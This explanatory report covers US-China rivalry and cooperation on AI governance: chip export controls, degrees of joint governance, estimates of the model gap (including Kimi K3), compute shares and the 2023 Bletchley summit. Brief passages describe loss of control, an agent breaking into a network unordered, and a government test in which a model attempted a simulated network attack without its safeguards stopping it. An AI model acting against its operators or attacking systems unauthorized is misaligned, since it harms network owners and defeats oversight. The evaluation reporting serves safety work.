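# The United States and China in AI: rivalry, cooperation and the effect on global governance

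## Background: the two countries, the technology and the kinds of agreement

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent, according to a United Nations scientific panel (summarised in UN News, 2026). An international rule for the most capable AI systems would have little effect if these two governments ignored it.

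The United States and China are rivals in AI, which each treats as a source of economic and military strength, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Yet their officials have talked about the dangers of AI since 2023, when the two presidents met in Woodside, California (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In May 2026 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "two leading AI powers" needed to work together on governing AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

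The two governments use different names for AI. The Trump administration has called it "super intelligence", or SI, since 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the White House announced after the September 2026 summit that the leaders had agreed on that wording, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account used "AI". The US government uses SI to mean AI in general, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems that surpass humans.

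### Models, chips and the rules on selling them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many jobs, from summarising text to writing computer code. Definitions of the frontier differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an organisation that China hosts, uses a wider definition. It includes robots and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) as well as the models they run on, and it sets no threshold for size or computing power.

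In the United States, by contrast, national-security agencies lead a classified test of a model's hacking abilities, and the result decides whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies on both sides. An executive order of June 2026 set up this process. The difference matters when two governments have to decide which models a rule covers. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to begin with such basic terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

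Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run these models. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. The first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model also takes compute, and newer models use more because they work through long intermediate steps before answering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told TIME that compute is arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress.

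Compute is also the ingredient that a government can most easily withhold. Chips are physical goods that have to cross a border to reach a foreign buyer, and few companies can make the best ones. Ideas are harder to control because they spread through papers and the people who know them.

Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of goods or technology to another country. The United States has limited Chinese access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools since October 2022, and the limits change with politics. In November 2026 the best AI chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That same week the Commerce Department tightened the rules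 on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. The department can also apply the same law to AI models. In mid-2026 it issued an order to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. China also banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and then suspended the ban, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions.

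AI capabilities can get past any such barrier in two ways. The first is the publication of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once copies are out, the developer cannot recall them. The second is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so a student can acquire some of the abilities of a closed model. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation always requires a teacher, it helps developers who are behind close the gap but cannot directly advance the frontier.

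### What "leading" in AI means

AI leadership can mean having the strongest models, the most compute, the widest use, or the most influence over the rules. Politicians in both capitals talk about these as if they were one race.

The United States leads China in compute, while China leads in open-weight models and can point to their downloads, so each country can correctly claim to be ahead in AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. But Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and American firms have adopted them. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US government was exploring whether to limit that use, while Chinese officials were discussing curbs on foreign access to the country's most capable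 models.

### Who acts on each side

In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the frontier models. The White House sets policy and issues executive orders. The Commerce Department runs the chip controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Asia Society describes as the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot block a release.

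The Treasury is a less obvious participant, but Bessent leads on AI with China because the AI talks grew out of trade negotiations that the president had already given him. His usual counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio deals with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. The calls reported in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) follow this pattern.

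In China, the Communist Party leadership outranks all the ministries. Below President Xi Jinping, Asia Society singles out two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body: Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the commission that oversees the internet regulator, and Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China in international AI talks but has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct other agencies. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy and has sent a vice minister to AI safety meetings abroad. The Ministry of Commerce has more leverage, through export controls and trade measures.

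The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has more control over Chinese AI companies than any other agency. It requires security assessments from developers of large language models, such as Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek, and runs the registration system that serves as the main control on generative AI services.

Asia Society's analysts find that, in both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the people with the authority to make decisions. They concede that mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental. Still, their finding is a reason not to read too much into an agreement between the two presidents, because lower-level officials have to be able to carry it out.

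### Four degrees of joint governance

Joint governance is any arrangement in which the US and Chinese governments manage AI together. It has four levels: talks, warnings about incidents, shared standards and binding limits. Each level has a precedent in earlier technologies and disputes.

Governments can hold talks without committing to anything. Between 1955 and 1970, when the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing, American and Chinese ambassadors met 136 times, first in Geneva and later in Warsaw. They settled almost nothing after an early agreement on letting civilians go home, but the meetings let each government ask the other what it meant.

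Under a warning agreement, each country tells the other when something has gone wrong that the other might misread. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. With AI, an agent could break into a foreign computer network without anyone having ordered it to, and the victim might mistake the accident for an attack. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

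A line of communication does little by itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for passing the news on. Agreeing on that threshold may take time. The World Internet Conference's definition of an AI incident includes infringements of rights and loss of property, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

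Shared standards go further, because they shape engineers' everyday work. The standard example is civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that grew out of a 1944 convention, sets common rules on matters such as airworthiness and pilot licences. Even governments that deeply distrust each other let each other's airliners land. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be common methods for testing models before release. According to a commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, this was politically achievable because such standards mostly concern civilian products. That reasoning is much weaker now, because the main American test for frontier models is a secret measurement of how well they hack.

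Binding limits are promises not to build or do certain things. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missile launchers and agreed not to interfere with the satellites they used to count each other's launchers. Such counting is a form of verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal analysis of a possible AI pause, starts from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. In its model, a pause can be sustained only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the paper's worked example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules the deal out from the start. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because the satellites that can count missile silos cannot show what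 the chips inside a data centre are computing.

A country's promise about its conduct is not always binding. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Governments do not have to move through these degrees in order, or finish one before trying another. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline nine years before they agreed to cap missiles, while both arsenals were still growing.

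### Two parties, a club or every state

Agreements also differ in which countries join them. A bilateral agreement binds only the United States and China and needs only their signatures, but every other country is affected by the result without having a say in it.

A club brings together states that already agree on a good deal. Diplomats call them "like-minded countries", meaning allies and partners with similar political systems. The best-known club is the G7 of large industrial democracies. A newer one is Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). China is not a member of the G7 or Pax Silica.

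Other bodies are open to all states. All 193 member states had a seat at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Such a forum can represent the whole world, but it has to satisfy governments whose priorities differ widely. Tanner and colleagues report that, in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other participants ranked safety first.

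The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, fits neither description well. China proposed it to promote worldwide cooperation, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement that same month.

The two countries' rivalry extends to the choice of forum. In 2023 the Chinese government said it opposed "forming exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. Tech Policy Press' *From Competition to Cooperation* links this to the political scientist Robert Keohane's idea of contested multilateralism, in which states that dislike one institution shift to another or build their own.

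The number of countries in an agreement does not determine how strict it is. Two governments can share only a hotline, while nearly two hundred can join a treaty with inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers two strict agreements for AI. One is a bilateral deal in which the United States and China limit the scale of their training runs. The other is a multilateral treaty with its own inspection body, modelled on the agreements against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

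### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: China's government publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- February 2019: President Donald Trump signs an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- November 2023: Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety; Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet in Woodside.
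- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI.
- July 2026: The UN holds its Global Dialogue in Geneva; 29 countries sign the agreement that founds WAICO.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents.
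- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year.
- December 2026: The United States hosts the G20 summit in Florida, which Xi plans to attend.

Which degrees of joint governance can exist between two states that compete over the same technology?

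## How each country has claimed to lead, and what the measures show

American and Chinese officials both cite their country's position in AI when they explain what they will and won't negotiate, so the size of the gap between the two countries matters for joint governance. Published estimates of the gap range from about five weeks to more than a year.

### China's claims, from the 2017 plan to Kimi K3

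China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, it was to lead the world in some technologies and applications, with a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

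The planners named no test for "leading", so officials could declare success in 2025 if China was ahead in almost anything. It would be harder to claim falsely that China had met the 2030 target. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) compared the two countries' funding, regulation, talent, spread of technology, models and compute, and found no area in which China clearly led. It thought China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States on its own timetable.

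Until 2025, China's claim to lead in AI was mostly about the future. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones and was widely reported to have cost $6 million to train. That figure covered only the computing time for the final training run of the model R1 was built on, not the earlier research. Investors were alarmed anyway, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

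The Chinese government also emphasises industrial use of AI. It wants AI in 90 per cent of key industrial sectors by 2030, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). Its "AI Plus" programme is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services, as Brookings describes it. In the essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that commentators often mistake such goals for achievements.

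On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date. K3 came first in a test of front-end coding (writing the visible part of websites) run by Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In Arena's text ranking it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 per cent less. Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

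Xi praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai that same week. But Graylin, Triolo and colleagues talked to leaders of Chinese labs there and found that the labs seem to publish their weights more for commercial than for political reasons (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

### American claims, from 2019 to 2026

Trump's executive order of February 2019 began from the premise that the United States already led the world in AI research and use. It directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets and to open more government data and computing power to researchers.

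In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its final report that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped that sort of target in September 2022. He said in a speech that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced chips the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike a two-generation lead, that goal can never be reached, so there is no point at which a government has met it and can decide to do something else. The first big chip restrictions followed three weeks after the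 speech.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and one of its three parts covers diplomacy and security. That part directs American agencies to help companies sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software, so that those countries don't depend on rivals. The agencies are also to tighten export controls, press allies to adopt matching ones, and oppose Chinese influence in international bodies that set AI rules. The plan treats diplomacy as a way to win the race and contains no proposal for talks with China about shared risks. It also concedes China's strength in open-weight models by encouraging American companies to publish their own, on the grounds that these could become global standards.

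Trump has described the lead in larger terms than his own advisers. He said three times in January 2026 that the United States led by "a lot" or "a tremendous amount". Experts put the lead at months, according to PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it was six months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated that a Chinese company needs six to 18 months to match each new best American model. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had put it at "nanoseconds", but Nvidia makes money when Washington lets it sell more chips to China.

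Trump repeated at the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States was leading "by a lot", Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reports. The same month, he said the lead was at least a year.

### Measuring the gap between models

Since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

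The method behind the index, item response theory, comes from school and psychological testing, where it allows a fair comparison between students who answered different questions. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, uses a simple version of it. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results at once. Hard tasks then tell the good models apart, and easy ones hardly affect their scores.

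CAISI used this method to compare 35 models on 16 tests and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. On published tests, the Chinese model did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scoring 90 per cent against 96 on a set of hard science questions and 97 against 100 on a mathematics competition. It trailed by more on PortBench, an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, where it scored 44 per cent against 78, and on a set of hacking puzzles, where it scored 32 against 71.

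Eight months is the more believable figure, because published questions can leak into training data and developers can tune a model for tests they know customers will look at. CAISI may have a motive to find Chinese models weak, since it belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions.

Stanford University researchers reached a very different conclusion in their 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. According to Business Today (2026), they wrote that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at about 3 per cent.

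A percentage is a poor measure of this lead because it depends on an arbitrary zero point. Stanford's researchers took the comparison from Arena, where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in that the difference between two ratings predicts how often each model wins. On a rating of 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means that voters would prefer the American answer roughly 56 times in 100. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, those odds would stay the same but the lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent. Voters also tend to ask everyday questions, and few of them can judge an answer in research mathematics.

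### A worked example: how far behind was Kimi K3?

A gap in months usually means how long ago the best American model reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated this gap for Kimi K3 soon after its announcement. Epoch had not yet published a score for the model, so scaling01 estimated a score of 155.5 from the first test results.

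OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, scored slightly less than that, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored more. Those dates are 161 and 133 days before 16 July, or about 5.3 and 4.4 months. K3's score was very close to GPT-5.3-Codex's, so the best single figure is about 5.3 months.

This looks more exact than it is. The 90 per cent confidence interval for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the interval alone spans almost four months of progress.

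The choice of index matters even more. Artificial Analysis publishes a popular index that gives 58 per cent of its weight to AI agents and short coding problems, areas where K3 is strong. The table gives the results for both indexes. For the "trend lines" results, scaling01 fitted a curve through each country's best models and measured the distance between the curves.

| How the gap is measured | Months |
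|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch index, forecast time to match Mythos Preview, from its announcement | 11 |
| The same, from its first use inside Anthropic | 12.4 |

If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index and never on Epoch's.

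Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The usual calculation leaves it out because K3 didn't reach its score. Instead, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match it around 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. But Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos since 24 February, and the gap is a little over a year if counted from then. Only this last calculation reaches Trump's figure, and it depends on a forecast and on the assumption that the staff had the version announced in April.

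Unreleased models complicate every public estimate. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month figure, though the addition is the writer's personal estimate.

K3's performance was also uneven, which a single score does not show. In front-end coding it beat every American model, but on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, it got about 39 per cent right while some American models came close to 90, as The Decoder reports. It was weaker still at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes asked models to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.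 The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. For governments worried about cyberattacks, these results matter more than a front-end coding ranking, and a model that is months behind can still do damage once its weights are public.

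The amount of progress made in a month also varies. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones, but eight points behind in score. At 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress. So the gap in months narrowed partly because the frontier was moving faster, while open-weight models remained about as far behind in ability as before. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind and probably six, and added that "the months are denser now".

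By December 2026, most estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models were back at six to seven months. The gap may grow to nine months as chip controls and measures against distillation take effect, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Compute: a wider lead, but harder to count

The United States is much further ahead in compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch tracks chip purchases and converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures compute in electrical power and puts China's share at about 11 per cent, about the same as Epoch's estimate from trade data.

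Counting chips by owner or location leaves out of China's total the chips that Chinese labs use through partners abroad. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that the labs still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips they reach this way. Rated speed can also mislead. By that measure, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute, but Epoch AI cautions that real performance may differ, and Chinese engineers told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind.

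The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to count the computing power that labs can use, including what Chinese labs rent abroad. It found that the top American labs had about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, as ChinaTalk reports. Yet the gap in models is only half a year or so. Each step up in ability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a 16-fold advantage should be worth only about 13 months, and the institute estimates that distillation offsets about half of that. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin, since it comes from a few experiments such as those DeepSeek published with R1. The AI Futures Project, which puts the national advantage at about five to one, has another explanation: both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so no single lab trains with the whole national stock.

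### Downloads, use and research

Downloads are the usual evidence for China's lead in open-weight models. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had about 17 per cent of downloads of new models, and American developers had just under 16 per cent.

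Download counts have major limitations. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, a tiny model counts as much as a giant one, and nobody can see what people do with the files afterwards. The counts also leave out closed models, from which American companies earn their money. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week, according to 80,000 Hours. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

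The claim that Chinese models are cheaper is mostly right. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. But buyers who need the most capable model can't get it from a Chinese company.

In research, China leads on volume. Stanford's 2025 index credited it with 23 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2023 and almost 70 per cent of AI patents granted. The United States leads in top models and influential patents, according to the 2026 edition. Publication counts measure the frontier less well than they used to, because the leading American companies now keep many of their important methods secret. The counts also assign work to the country where the author is employed, so work by Chinese researchers at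 American institutions counts as American. Researchers of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, according to Qian, and of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

### What the claims are for

American officials say both that the United States is ahead in AI and that it may fall behind. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that Bessent made both claims in a single speech in June 2026. He said that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead" and that the biggest risk in AI was "China getting ahead of us".

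Both statements can be true, since a lead of half a year is real but easy to lose. They are used to justify different policies. Being ahead is given as a reason not to share, and the danger of losing as a reason not to regulate or slow down. After the September summit, Trump said he would rather not combine American and Chinese work on AI, because the leader doesn't open up access, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*. In July he accused opponents of new power plants and data centres of wanting to "hand the AI race to China", as The Korea Herald's *Trump says he will raise AI with Xi at September summit* reports. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, also argued from the small lead, saying that with China only six to nine months behind, "every month counts".

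When Chinese diplomats call the two countries "leading AI powers", they are asking for China to be treated as an equal, whatever the benchmarks show. The Chinese government can offer cheap open models to developing countries and cite each strong release as evidence that American chip controls don't work. Yet Chinese officials also complain that others are holding the country back. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development in September 2026, a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair to Chinese competitors, according to WVIA.

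Each side attributes the talks to its own strength. Bessent thinks China joined them because it is behind. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington wanted the September summit because it feared falling behind. Either explanation is consistent with the talks having taken place.

Better measurements of the lead may not change much in Washington. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which would make the length of the lead in months decisive. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, no one had a clear answer.

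## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023: who was invited, who attended and who signed

The American and Chinese governments both attended a summit on the dangers of AI on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted it at Bletchley Park, a country house outside London. On the first day, the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI safety. On the second, a smaller group of governments backed joint testing of new models, and the official list of that group did not include China.

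### The dispute over inviting China

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, on a visit to the United States. In a press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, his government promised to bring together "key countries", leading technology companies and researchers. Hughes (2023) recalled in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that Sunak had also said the summit would be open to "like-minded" countries. That phrase usually means allies, so it seemed to rule China out.

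By August the British government was keen to invite China, but Japan disagreed. The Chinese state-run Global Times said the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported the dispute from sources in both governments. In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of expert views published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts counted Japan among the critics who wanted the meeting to focus on building consensus. Japan chaired the G7 that year and was leading the group's work on AI rules, so it already had a forum that did not include China.

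James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation on 19 September, just after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act in a case that involved China. The man said he was completely innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the technology. When reporters asked whether China counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman called it an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge", and said that Britain should engage with it only when this served the British public.

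Hughes also reported that Sunak's representatives were still working out "the precise nature" of China's participation. According to a later Global Times article, the Guardian reported that same month that Sunak was considering excluding Chinese officials from half of the summit. In the article, Qin An, a Chinese security scholar, complained that the "like-minded" countries were following the United States and forming a "small circle". If the Guardian was right, British officials were considering a restricted session more than a month before the summit, so the idea cannot have been a response to anything the Chinese delegation did at Bletchley.

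In late October Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor and fellow Conservative, wrote to urge him to reconsider. She wanted Britain to work with its allies, not with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, answered such critics at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. He said that governments did not yet share an understanding of the risks of AI and could not hope to address them together without one. There could therefore be "no serious strategy for AI", he said, without at least trying to engage every leading AI power. Jonathan Berry, his minister for AI, gave a more practical reason in City A.M.'s *UK minister*. He argued that the world would not be safe if China had one method of ensuring safety and everyone else had another.

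Truss and Sunak were partly arguing about different things. Truss objected that Britain could not trust the Chinese government. Such trust matters most when governments share sensitive material, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Sunak was defending an invitation to discuss risks, which requires much less trust.

Jane Hartley, the American ambassador, said her government had told the British that it was their summit and they could invite China if they wanted to. "This is the UK invitation, this is not the U.S.," she told Reuters in a story carried by GDN Online.

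China accepted, but on 30 October Chatham House thought China might still pull out because the United States had tightened its chip controls on 17 October. Britain hoped China would come, partly because several G7 leaders were planning to stay away. Chatham House expected a Chinese delegation to make the summit more significant and help Britain establish a role in governing AI.

### What each government announced beforehand

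In the two weeks before the summit both powers, and the host, published plans that supported their claims to lead on rules.

Xi presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) confirms the date. The new American chip rules had come out the day before, and Chatham House read the Initiative's opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" as a reference to them.

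President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit opened, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* quotes the order's purpose as ensuring that "America leads the way" in both the benefits and the risks of the technology. Companies that trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations, a very high threshold, had to tell the government about them and hand over their safety test results. The order was the strictest American rule on frontier models at the time, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

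On the same day, 30 October, the G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It came out of talks that Japan had launched that May as the G7's chair.

Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London on 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley. She argued that AI safety should cover harms people were already suffering, such as faulty algorithms that cost patients their health care, as well as the extreme risks on Sunak's agenda. She also announced an American AI safety institute, and said that about 30 countries had endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the United States had first issued in February and which China had not endorsed.

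Sunak was competing too, having said in the summer that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". On 26 October he announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own six days later.

The American measures were either domestic rules or agreements with friendly countries. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said he thought many people in the US government hoped that export restrictions would be enough to govern AI, but he saw "real reasons to question that".

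### 1 November: one stage and one declaration

Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared a stage at the opening session. Raimondo's department had announced the new chip rules two weeks earlier.

Raimondo said the United States was showing "unbelievable leadership" on safer AI, and cited the voluntary commitments American companies had made to their government. She announced the plan for a safety institute and called for more shared research and "policy alignment across the globe", according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023). The institute still exists, but the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025.

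Wu said that China was willing to talk about AI safety "with all sides" and to contribute to an international mechanism with broad participation. Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters, using the official translation, reported him as also saying that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI, and that AI technologies should be available to the public "on open source terms". *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, adds that Wu called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a bigger say in governing it.

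Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS interpreted both points Reuters highlighted as complaints. He told Henshall that the remark about equal rights alluded to the American chip restrictions, and that the remark about open release defended a practice that benefits China and that some people in the West were starting to abandon for fear of misuse.

The disagreement over open release at the summit was not simply between China and the West. Tang (2023) reported in *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* that Jean-Noël Barrot, France's minister for digital issues, also argued against giving up on open source. On the day that the Chinese minister called for open release, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI. The roundtable summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes a warning that nobody can withdraw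 an open model with dangerous capabilities once its developer has released it. British officials discussed the summary with Zeng before they published it.
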